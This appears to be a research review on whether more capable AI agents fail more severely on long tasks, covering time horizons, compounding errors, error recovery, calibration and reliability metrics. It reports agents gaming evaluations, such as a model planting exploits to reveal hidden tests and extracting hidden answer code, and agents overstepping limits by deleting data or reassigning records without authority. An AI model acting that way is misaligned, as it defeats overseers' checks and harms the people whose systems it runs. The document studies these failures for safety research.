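# Do more capable AI models fail worse on long tasks?

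## What counts as a severe failure on a long task

An AI agent is a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write text and code) that works step by step towards an assigned goal, using tools such as a web browser, a command line or a company's database. In 2023 the best models could finish software jobs that take a programmer a few minutes. By 2026 the best models could finish many that take a working day, and people were giving them jobs of that size. Some of these jobs still go wrong, and researchers disagree about whether stronger models fail more or less severely than weaker ones. Part of the disagreement is about facts, but a good part comes from the choice of tasks used to compare models and from the word "worse", which can refer to at least four different properties of a failure.

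### Capability, reliability and long tasks

Capability is how often a model succeeds on short tasks. The usual score is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. A stricter score is pass^k, the chance that all k separate attempts at the same task succeed. If an agent gets a task right 90% of the time and the attempts are independent, its chance of five successes in a row is 0.9^5, or about 59%. OpenAI published a score of this kind in November 2026. Its model GPT-6.2 Astra correctly answered 62.5% of the questions on all five attempts in a test on real spreadsheets and reports, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

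Two agents with the same pass@1 can differ greatly in pass^k. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page from the Berkeley nonprofit METR, reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, its pass@1 would be 50% and its pass^5 about 34%. An agent with an even chance on every task would have the same pass@1, but its pass^5 would be about 3%. A user could also learn which tasks not to give GPT-5, which wouldn't be possible with the other agent because it would be equally likely to fail on any task.

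In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrow the idea of reliability from aviation and nuclear engineering and divide it into four parts. Consistency is whether an agent keeps succeeding across repeated runs, which pass^k measures (a metric they credit to Yao and colleagues, 2024). Robustness is whether it still succeeds when conditions change slightly, such as when a tool times out or a user rephrases the request. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence predicts its success, and safety is whether the harm is limited when something goes wrong. They treat all four as independent of raw capability, so a weak system can be very reliable within a narrow range of jobs.

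A long-horizon task has many steps that depend on one another and typically takes a skilled person hours. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed. Models do worse on such tasks, but researchers have not yet separated the possible causes. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, an essay that draws on experience at METR, lists five: long tasks call for more judgment, need more specialised knowledge, offer more chances for a random slip, take the model further from its training conditions, and require it to budget time and computing power.

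### How far time horizons had grown by 2026

The best-known measure of progress on long tasks is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, and defines the length of each task as the geometric mean of their successful times. For some tasks it uses expert estimates instead. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve relating the model's probability of success to the human times. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%, and METR also publishes an 80% horizon. A 50% horizon of 12 hours means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a human expert 12 hours. It does not mean that the model can work alone for 12 hours, and when the model succeeds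 it is usually several times faster than the expert.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives round figures for the growth: 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew by a factor of 180 in 35 months, doubling about every 4.7 months. The broad trend does not seem to depend on one set of tasks. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger suite in January, the new values were mostly within the old confidence intervals.

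The highest estimates are imprecise. Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, and METR calls anything above that unreliable because only five of the suite's 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was either 11.3 hours or more than 270, depending on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

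METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Models were weaker where success depends on judgment. For instance, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, although newer models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

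Success rates on ordinary work are lower than these horizons suggest. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports internal OpenAI figures showing that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours should complete well over a third of the longer tasks if they were comparable to METR's. But METR's tasks are self-contained, mostly well specified and can be scored by a program, while a job inside a company often depends on earlier conversations and has no agreed test of success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes that extrapolations from METR's chart badly overestimate what agents can do on real research work. OpenAI's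 figures support him on how often agents currently succeed, but they are less damaging to METR's trend, since the success rate on the longer tasks nearly tripled.

All these numbers measure only how often agents fail. METR gives an agent that stops and asks for help the same score as one that wipes the disk.

### Four parts of a bad failure

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer records from an old database to a new one, a task that would take an engineer a day. How bad a failure would be depends on several things that people often treat as one.

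The first measure is how often the agent fails, for example on 3 out of 100 long tasks or on 30. This rate describes many runs together, and most benchmarks report only this measure.

Severity also depends on how much of the task is left undone. The agent may stop with 95% of the records moved or with 5%, and the scoring method determines whether that difference shows. IBTimes UK describes two tests with different methods. The headline comparison for Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, gives partial credit. The main score for Harvey LAB-AA, a legal test, gives zero to any submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation. All-or-nothing scoring suits a court filing, but it would be a poor guide to the database job, where an engineer could finish the last 5% in an hour.

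An agent can also do harm beyond failing its task, for example by deleting the backups to free disk space or sending a test email to every customer. Rabanser and colleagues centre their idea of safety on such harm, which is possible when an agent can change data and trigger irreversible side effects. An agent can also break rules in a run that looks like a success. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model in some runs planted exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests, and in another task extracted the hidden source code that contained the expected answer. A score based on the final answer alone would have marked such runs as passes, so they would not appear in a count of failed tasks. Nobody outside the test environment came to harm, but the same behaviour might do harm on a company's live system.

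The last factor is whether anyone notices in time to reverse the damage. Deleting backups does far less harm if an engineer notices the same afternoon than if she finds out a month later. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), a standard paper in risk analysis, counts awareness itself as a safeguard, since a hole in the road around the corner is less of a risk to a driver who knows about it. For agents, the main safeguard of this kind is a person who reviews the work. Rabanser and colleagues think this is why coding assistants spread despite imperfect reliability, since a programmer approves the code before it takes effect, whereas an unattended customer-service agent can issue a refund before anyone checks it. Long tasks probably weaken this safeguard, because the reviewer has more to read and did not see the decisions being made. Running many agents at once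 probably weakens it too. By mid-October 2026, according to iXBT, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at the same time, and over a tenth were running at least sixteen.

The severity of a failure is how much harm or loss it causes when it happens. It depends on how much work the agent leaves unfinished, how much harm it causes outside the task, and the chance that the damage can be undone. Severity doesn't include how often failures happen, so an agent can fail less often but more severely.

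### Probability and severity

Engineers commonly combine the two by multiplication:

expected harm = probability of failure × average severity of a failure

TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, from an engineering textbook, defines the risk of a single scenario as the same product, in units such as euros per year. Rabanser and colleagues also base their safety score on this product, which they call the classical formulation of Kaplan and Garrick.

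Kaplan and Garrick defined risk as a set of triplets {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, in which sᵢ is something that can happen, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ is the damage if it happens. They called "probability times consequence" a misleading definition because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance whenever the two products match. Multiplying probability by consequence reduces the list of triplets to an average, and they thought a single number was not enough to convey the idea of risk.

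Two hypothetical agents show why the distinction matters. Here a failure is a run in which the agent breaks a rule. Severity is scored from 0 to 1 using the Princeton scale of Rabanser and colleagues, which gives a minor violation 0.25 and a grave one 1.0.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs in which it breaks a rule | 20% | 4% |
| Average severity of a violation | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Expected harm per run | 0.05 | 0.04 |
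| Total harm in 1,000 runs | 50 | 40 |

B has the lower expected harm, but each of its failures is four times as bad. Which is better depends on how much harm the user can tolerate from a single failure. A firm that can absorb two hundred small errors but not one destroyed database has good reason to prefer A.

The ranking is also easy to reverse. A breaks rules five times as often as B, so B has lower expected harm only if its violations are less than five times as severe. On this scale they are four times as severe, but that ratio is a convention. If a lost database is a hundred times as harmful as a wrong refund, B is far worse. Even at four times the severity, B does more total harm if people trust it more and run it more than 1.25 times as often as A.

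Averages can also hide how often grave violations occur. Suppose three quarters of A's violations were harmless and the remaining quarter were as grave as B's. The average severity would still be 0.25 and the expected harm still 0.05, but A would now cause a grave violation in 5% of its runs, against 4% for B. Detecting this requires the whole distribution, which Kaplan and Garrick draw as a curve of the probability that damage reaches at least a given level. They also allow for several kinds of damage, such as lives and property, without converting them to one scale. They reserve an "other" category for scenarios the analyst has not thought of, whereas a benchmark that checks an agent against a fixed list of rules has no such category.

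### Three comparisons and five views

The claim that more capable models fail worse can be tested only once the tasks are specified. In a same-task comparison, every model attempts identical tasks, as in the work of METR and of Rabanser and colleagues. In an edge-of-ability comparison, each model attempts tasks it can only just do, for instance tasks as long as its own 50% time horizon, which would be four minutes for GPT-4 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Both models would then fail half the time by definition, so they could differ only in how severe their failures are, and a failed 12-hour task has more work to lose.

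A delegated-task comparison looks at the tasks people actually hand over to models. It is the closest to what an employer or regulator cares about, but it is hard to interpret because the tasks change along with the models. OpenAI cautioned that its own success rates depend partly on which tasks staff gave to agents, and that these may have changed as the agents improved. A high score on standard tests also doesn't guarantee acceptable work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of capabilities, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

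Five views compete over what happens to long-task failures as models become more capable:

- Failures become rarer and milder, because a better model makes fewer mistakes and repairs more of them.
- Reliability is a separate property from capability and improves more slowly, so that agents look ready for long tasks before they are.
- Stronger agents fail worse because they attempt more, and people give them more to attempt.
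- Failures on hard tasks grow more random, with errors that vary from one attempt to the next and are therefore harder to anticipate.
- Competence enlarges the damage, because an agent that is good at carrying out plans is also good at carrying out a mistaken or forbidden one.

Some of these claims can be true together. If Agent B were the successor of Agent A, its record would support the claims that failures become rarer and that competence increases the damage. It would contradict only the claim that failures also become milder.

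## The case that capability makes long-task failures rarer and milder

The argument that failures become rarer starts with arithmetic. Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, whatever happened on the other steps, and a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing t steps is then p^t. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, set this chance equal to a required success rate s and solve for the number of steps, H:

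p^H = s, so H = ln s / ln p

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing a task of about 693 steps, so a gain of less than one percentage point in per-step accuracy lets it handle tasks ten times as long.

| Per-step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Failure rate on a 50-step task |
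| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 7 | 2 | 99.5% |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 39.5% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 4.9% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 0.5% |

When p is close to 1, the 50% figure is roughly 0.69/(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the task length. Raising p from 99.8% to 99.9% would barely show on a test of short tasks, but it would take the agent from 346 steps to 693. This is why Sinha and colleagues think that time horizons can keep growing exponentially while scores on short tests seem to level off. Yann LeCun, a long-standing critic of language models, used similar assumptions in 2023 to reach a more pessimistic conclusion, in a slide deck that includes the line "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Both arguments use the same formula, and its result depends on how close p is to 1.

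Failures become rarer in this sense only on tasks of a fixed length, not on tasks chosen to match each model's horizon. The derivation also assumes steps are independent, which a later section examines, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. It has no term for severity, so it counts every failure the same.

### Testing execution without planning

Sinha and colleagues then tested whether models can carry out a long plan when they have nothing left to work out. They gave the model a prompt containing a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The dictionary supplies all the knowledge the task needs, and the named words are the plan, so any failure is a failure of execution.

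The experiment used Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Google's Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion, all of which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All except the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. The larger models then kept a correct total for many more turns than the smaller ones, and the benefit of size showed no sign of shrinking. This is good evidence for the view, because even smaller models that could do a single step almost perfectly lost the correct total sooner.

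Still, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant per-step accuracy of about 95.5% would produce that result, but Qwen3-32B started out nearly perfect, so its accuracy must have fallen along the way.

Models may get worse during a long task because their context (the text they have to take into account) grows longer, or because it contains their own mistakes. To separate the two explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the chat history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, larger models were more accurate, and those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were nearly perfect. With more errors in the history, accuracy fell, even for the very large models. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning,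 a tendency to make more errors once earlier errors are in the context. They suggest that it comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation of a text, which for a record full of errors is another error.

So scale fixed the problem of long contexts but not self-conditioning. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found something similar when it studied how wrong answers earlier in a conversation affect later ones. Performance dropped by 10% to 62% across the models tested, and a model's initial competence was not strongly correlated with its susceptibility.

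Reasoning models did much better. These models write out a chain of thought before answering, and their developers train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. When Sinha and colleagues switched on this mode in the Qwen3 models, accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer was wrong. They suggest that the training may weaken the tendency to continue a text in the same vein, or that the models may work out each turn afresh, since their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. The conference abstract of *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* makes the weaker claim that thinking models "self-condition less". Telling a model to check its previous total was not enough. The Gemma3 models improved at first but then ran out of context sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models often made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

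Reasoning also increased how much a model could do in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues searched for the largest number of additions that each model could complete at 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 could complete no more than six. Among the reasoning models, GPT-5 completed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the compounding formula held exactly, GPT-5's per-step accuracy would be about 99.99% and Gemini's about 99.81%, so a gap of less than 0.2 percentage points would account for an eighteenfold difference in length.

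Sinha and colleagues describe success on their addition task as necessary but not sufficient for real long-horizon work. To see whether self-conditioning occurs in more realistic settings, they read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of the failures in GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game) resembled it. These are rough estimates, since whether a step in such a task was correct is often a matter of opinion. All of the results concern how often models go wrong. The addition experiment can't be used to compare the severity of failures, because a wrong total harms nobody.

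### Noticing and repairing mistakes

The formula counts every mistake as fatal, which is too pessimistic for an agent that can fix some of them. If the agent repairs a share r of its mistakes in time, its rate of fatal errors per step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). At 99% accuracy, an agent that repairs half of its mistakes can complete about 138 steps with a 50% chance of success. One that repairs nine tenths can complete 693, the same as an agent with 99.9% accuracy that repairs none. If more capable models make fewer mistakes and repair a larger share of them, the two gains multiply.

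*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence of this. It covers 1,403 errors that agents made during ordinary web and desktop tasks, each labeled by whether the agent later fixed it without help. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9%. The gap was about the same on tasks where both models and Kimi K2.5 had all made errors. The newer model also made about half as many errors per run. With fewer errors and a higher repair rate, it left roughly 0.35 errors per run unrepaired, compared with 1.05 for the older model.

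Whether an agent repairs all of its errors seems to matter more than how many it repairs. Duan and colleagues found that agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they repaired every error, 18.0% where they repaired some, and 20.6% where they repaired none. Runs with complete repair probably involved easier tasks or fewer errors, so these figures don't isolate the effect of repair, but they fit the assumption that one unrepaired error is often enough to make a task fail.

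A comparison in video games points the same way. *GTAGym* (2026) marked the first relevant error in 565 runs by six models and checked whether the agent recovered, meaning it was making progress again within ten decisions. OpenAI's Astra recovered in 65.7% of cases and its Sol model in 49.3%, while the other four models ranged from 21.6% to 25.6%. Some of these errors were very easy to notice and undo, such as driving off the road.

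Errors that go unnoticed at first are much harder to recover from. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) took failed runs on long desktop tasks, restored the computer to its state between 0 and 25 steps after the decisive mistake, and let an agent continue without warning it of the mistake. They tested six agents, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. No agent noticed more than 44.0% of the errors at any of these points, and none completed more than 25.5% of the tasks, even when a task counted as complete if at least one of three attempts succeeded. Kimi-K3 solved 66.9% of tasks in a related benchmark from a clean start, but noticed at most 18.5% of the errors in its own failed runs.

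Hu and colleagues' results differ from Duan and colleagues' partly because the two groups chose their errors differently. Duan and colleagues counted every error they could find, including slips such as typing into the wrong field, and the typical repair took only two steps. Hu and colleagues looked at failed runs and defined the decisive mistake as the earliest action that the agent never undid, so they tested agents only on mistakes that at least one agent had already missed. Most of these mistakes came from planning or from misreading the screen, such as choosing records from the wrong year, and the median mistake took 17 steps to become apparent. Both results can be right, since an agent may repair most of its errors quickly and still be poor at finding the rest.

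Training can improve recovery from mistakes, which supports the case that recovery will get better. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on examples of agents finding and fixing old mistakes. The share of errors it noticed rose from 19.9% to 35.2%, and its success rate from a clean start rose from 9.2% to 24.5% on the related benchmark. When the fine-tuned model took over Kimi-K3's failed attempts soon after the mistake, it recovered better than Kimi-K3 did. A developer could evidently improve recovery substantially without building a larger model.

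*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) set a stricter test. Each of 12 models continued from the same 129 errors, which came from agents' own attempts at tasks such as banking, telecom support and managing personal apps. A complete recovery required fixing the error, leaving protected data alone and finishing the task. In conversations with a customer, the model also had to tell the customer what had gone wrong. The best model recovered completely in 16% of cases without help and in 27% with detailed guidance on the repair. Models differed widely. On 18 banking and telecom errors with a known fix, GPT-6.1-sol with guidance recovered completely from 13, while Llama-3.3-70B, an older and weaker model, corrected 10 but never recovered completely.

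A model can complete a task without undoing the damage from an error. In the personal-app tasks, which only openly available models attempted, 40 of the 84 successful runs left the original error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment. Dokme and colleagues also proved that 15 of the 129 errors were impossible to fix with the tools available. Wherever they could identify exactly when repair became impossible, it was at the mistaken action itself, so better error detection afterwards would not have helped.

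Self-conditioning complicates recovery in another way, because an agent that ignores its past mistakes can avoid repeating them but has to know about them to repair them. Sinha and colleagues found that hiding earlier turns from a model reduced self-conditioning, and this worked because an old answer in their task was only text. In a real database, the mistake remains after its record is removed from the agent's history. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, stopped agents after they had saved a wrong value and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. The new agent got 66% of the next few items right when it had a truthful note about the mistake, compared with 51% when it had an uninformative note of equal length. Changing the history to show that the correct value had been saved lowered the share from 50% to 44%.

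### Knowing when to ask

An agent can avoid an irreversible mistake only by stopping before it acts. Here the view relies on calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Suppose an agent is about to delete an old database, and a wrong deletion would lose 100 hours of work. If the agent is 70% sure that the backup is complete, the expected loss from going ahead is 30 hours, so a five-minute question to an engineer is obviously worthwhile. If it is wrongly 99.99% sure, the expected loss appears to be 36 seconds, so it has no reason to ask. Better calibration would therefore prevent harm even if the agent knew no more about the database.

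An agent that asked about everything would be safe but fairly useless on a long task. *DelegationBench* (2026) tests how models handle this trade-off. Models must choose between acting, asking for permission, requesting a missing fact and refusing. The test includes pairs of situations that differ in only one respect, such as how serious a mistake would be, so a model could not get both right just by being more cautious.

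*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) provides the most useful comparison of the damage done by weaker and stronger models. Khurdi ran nine models repeatedly on 20 tasks in simulated customer-service and IT systems, and compared the database before and after each run to detect damage, defined as an irreversible change that the agent had no authority to make. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, did damage on 7 of the 20 tasks, while each of the four most capable, including Claude Opus 4.6, did damage on only one. The trend is uneven, with models in the middle of the range doing damage on two or three tasks, and Khurdi cautions that the models also differ in their developers and training methods. The results fit with the falling rate of rule violations in newer models, which the next section covers.

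The four most capable models all did their damage on the same task, which required a board's approval before an IT change. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 27 of its 32 runs on this task and did damage in the other 5, so all its failures there were harmful. Two less capable models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-32B, each did damage in only 1 of 16 runs, though with so few runs the difference may be chance. Khurdi designed the tasks to provoke damage, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary work. But they show that even when a model does damage on fewer tasks, its remaining failures can still be harmful.

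Khurdi's rates also don't measure how large the damage was. In one run, a model reassigned 189 customer cases it should not have touched, and this counted as "low" on his severity scale because reassigning a single case is a minor action. The fall from seven tasks to one is good evidence that harmful failures become rarer with capability, but it doesn't show whether each one becomes milder.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) tested agents' caution by recreating ten real incidents in which agents had destroyed data. It ran two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6-sol and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, without a person to approve their actions. In nine of the ten recreations, neither agent did any harm in 27 sessions. One of these was based on an agent that had deleted a database on the coding platform Replit during a freeze on changes, and there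 both agents asked for permission first. In the tenth recreation, which involved placeholder files, both repeated the original deletion every time. Neither model could detect a danger that the user's own check also missed, such as a placeholder with the right checksum (a short code for confirming that a file is intact).

This looks like considerable progress since the original incidents, but some of it is probably a selection effect. Incidents become known because something went wrong, and Khurdi found no task on which any model did damage in every run. If the original agent had a 20% chance of deleting the database, it would complete three repeat sessions without doing harm about half the time. To show that newer models are more cautious, researchers would need to run the older models through the same recreations. Even 27 harmless sessions are compatible with a harm rate of up to about 10%,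 if the sessions are independent.

Other experiments suggest that recognising a danger and acting on it are separate abilities. *SEAM* (2026) tests models on tasks where an ordinary confirmation would do harm because of a recorded fact about the person concerned. Models stated the fact correctly in 84% to 95% of tasks, and when asked about the same pages they flagged most of the harms they went on to cause. Asking them at the point of confirmation whether anything should stop it reduced harmful confirmations by only 5.3 percentage points without reasoning and 11.5 with it. Models answered that they should stop in 29% to 45% of harmful tasks when the fact was on the record in front of them, but in only 2% to 14% when they had read it in an email several screens earlier. Long tasks have more of these gaps between a warning and the action it applies to.

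An agent can also appear cautious only because of how the test is set up. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes cases in which an agent did no harm only because the simulated environment blocked it. It also describes agents that carried out an irreversible mass deletion without asking, although the instruction had escalated suspiciously from archiving a few items to deleting everything. In the *Pigeonholing* experiments, models became more confident after seeing earlier answers in their context, including wrong ones. An agent deep into a flawed task may therefore be less likely to ask than it was at the start, although nobody has tested this directly on long tasks with real consequences.

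### From rarer to milder

The compounding formula supports a limited version of the claim that failures become milder. In failed runs of a 693-step task, an agent with 99% accuracy per step makes its first mistake after about 99 steps on average, or 14% of the way through. An agent with 99.9% accuracy makes it after about 307 steps, or 44% of the way. The more accurate agent therefore leaves more sound work and less work that depends on the mistake. This benefit is limited, because the average position of the first mistake approaches the middle of the task as accuracy approaches 100%, but does not pass it. The benefit also concerns only how much work is left undone, and a late mistake could still do serious damage, such as deleting the backups.

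For harm outside the task, the argument also needs a premise about which mistakes a stronger model eliminates. Suppose a weak agent makes 90 small mistakes that waste an hour each and 10 serious ones that waste 20 hours each, for a total of 290 hours and an average of 2.9. A stronger agent avoids or repairs 80% of the small mistakes and half of the serious ones, leaving 18 small and 5 serious. Total harm falls by 59%, to 118 hours, but the average per remaining mistake rises to 5.1 hours. If the agent instead avoided or repaired half of the small mistakes and 80% of the serious ones, the total would fall to 85 hours and the average to 1.8.

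Let x be the harm done by one of the weaker agent's mistakes and r the chance that the stronger agent avoids or repairs that mistake. The average severity of the remaining mistakes is E[x(1 − r)] / E[1 − r], where E is the average over all the original mistakes. This is lower than the original average, E[x], exactly when x and r are positively correlated. Failures therefore become milder only if the stronger agent is more likely to eliminate serious mistakes than small ones. It would also have to avoid introducing new kinds of serious mistake, which later sections discuss.

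The evidence on repair suggests that agents could easily be less likely to fix serious errors than minor ones. The errors they fix tend to be visible within a step or two, while the ones they miss are hidden in files and databases that later work builds on. Some errors can't be undone at all. These can be minor, such as an email sent to the wrong colleague, but the most serious errors are often irreversible. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-horizon agents, discusses a related idea called the Error Depth Hypothesis, which holds that stronger models make fewer but structurally deeper errors that they are bad at correcting by themselves. That hypothesis came from work on models correcting their own reasoning without outside feedback, whereas agents often get test results and error messages, and a deep error is not necessarily harmful.

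Caution is the mechanism most likely to make the correlation positive, because an agent that asks before taking irreversible actions guards against the most harmful mistakes. The incident recreations are encouraging on this point, but the results in *SEAM* are not. None of these experiments scored the severity of each mistake and compared how often weaker and stronger models prevented or repaired it, which is needed to show that stronger models' failures are milder.

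## The case that reliability is a separate property and improves more slowly

An agent can succeed more often without its remaining failures becoming any easier to foresee or contain. Suppose an airline replaces an agent that handles 60% of refund requests correctly with one that handles 80%. If the new agent still approves a request on Monday and refuses an identical one on Tuesday, the airline has a more capable agent but can't rely on it much more than before. Rabanser and colleagues cite Zhou and colleagues' *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024) to support the claim that highly capable systems can be unreliable.

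The most detailed attempt to test this view on agents is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which appeared in February 2026 and in revised form at the machine-learning conference ICML. Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose much faster than consistency, but that newer models broke rules far less often. Most of their evidence concerns how often and how erratically agents fail, but they also scored how serious the rule violations were, which few other studies have done.

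### Separating reliability from accuracy

Yao and colleagues made repeated success a standard test in 2024 with τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. The agent must follow company rules, and it succeeds only if the company's database ends up in the right state. OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts at the shop tasks, but its chance of succeeding eight times in a row on the same task was only 25%, according to *Beyond pass@1* (2026). If it had had a 61% chance on every task and each attempt had been independent, its chance of eight straight successes would have been about 2%. GPT-4o, like GPT-5 in METR's tests, must therefore have been reliable on some tasks and much worse on others.

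A low pass^k can mean that an agent is erratic or simply that it can't do the tasks. Rabanser and colleagues wanted a score for erratic behaviour alone. They run each task several times, take the share of runs that succeed, p, and calculate

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

With five runs per task, the possible scores are:

| Successful runs | Score for the task |
| --- | --- |
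| 0 or 5 | 1.00 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.04 |

A score of 0.60 means that two randomly chosen recorded runs of the same task have different outcomes about a fifth of the time. The overall consistency score also measures whether the agent takes similar actions in a similar order and whether its cost and running time stay stable.

Robustness is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9, and so does one that drops from 20% to 18%.

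The predictability measures use the agent's confidence, which it rates from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. Calibration compares average confidence with the success rate among tasks with similar confidence ratings. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, so random ratings would score 0.5 on average. The overall predictability score combines both in a Brier score, which is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence rating divided by 100 and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

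Safety has two components, compliance and harm severity. Compliance is the share of runs in which the agent breaks no rule. Harm severity is the average severity of the worst violation in each remaining run, which a judge model rates as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1.0). An agent therefore can't get a low severity score just by breaking rules rarely. Rabanser and colleagues report 1 minus this average, so that higher is better, but the figures below give the average itself.

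The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because averaging could hide a rare disaster, so their main conclusion, that reliability has improved slowly, does not cover harm.

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo, date from spring 2024, and the newest include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 from April 2026. Each model attempted the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set, which require web browsing, reading files and running code. It also attempted 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues dropped the other 24 because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys.

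The protocol specified five runs of each task. Further runs paraphrased the instructions, with the typos and abbreviations of a hurried user, or changed the names and formats of data. In another condition, each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault.

The final version corrected two problems. First, agents could find GAIA's answers in three ways, including through copies on the web. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's dashboard, describes how the team closed these loopholes. Second, the original consistency formula gave zero to every task whose runs didn't all agree, which made agents look more erratic than they were. *New Paper*, a February blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the first version, reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%. With the corrected formula and the newer models, the dashboard's averages range from 55% to 87%.

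### Accuracy rose faster than consistency

Three models illustrate the trend. Their τ-bench scores come from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and their GAIA scores come from Princeton's *Benchmark* page. GPT-5.2 is the variant without extended reasoning.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
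| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, GAIA | 12.9% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
| Accuracy, τ-bench | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency, GAIA | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Outcome consistency, τ-bench | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Overall reliability, GAIA | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Overall reliability, τ-bench | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

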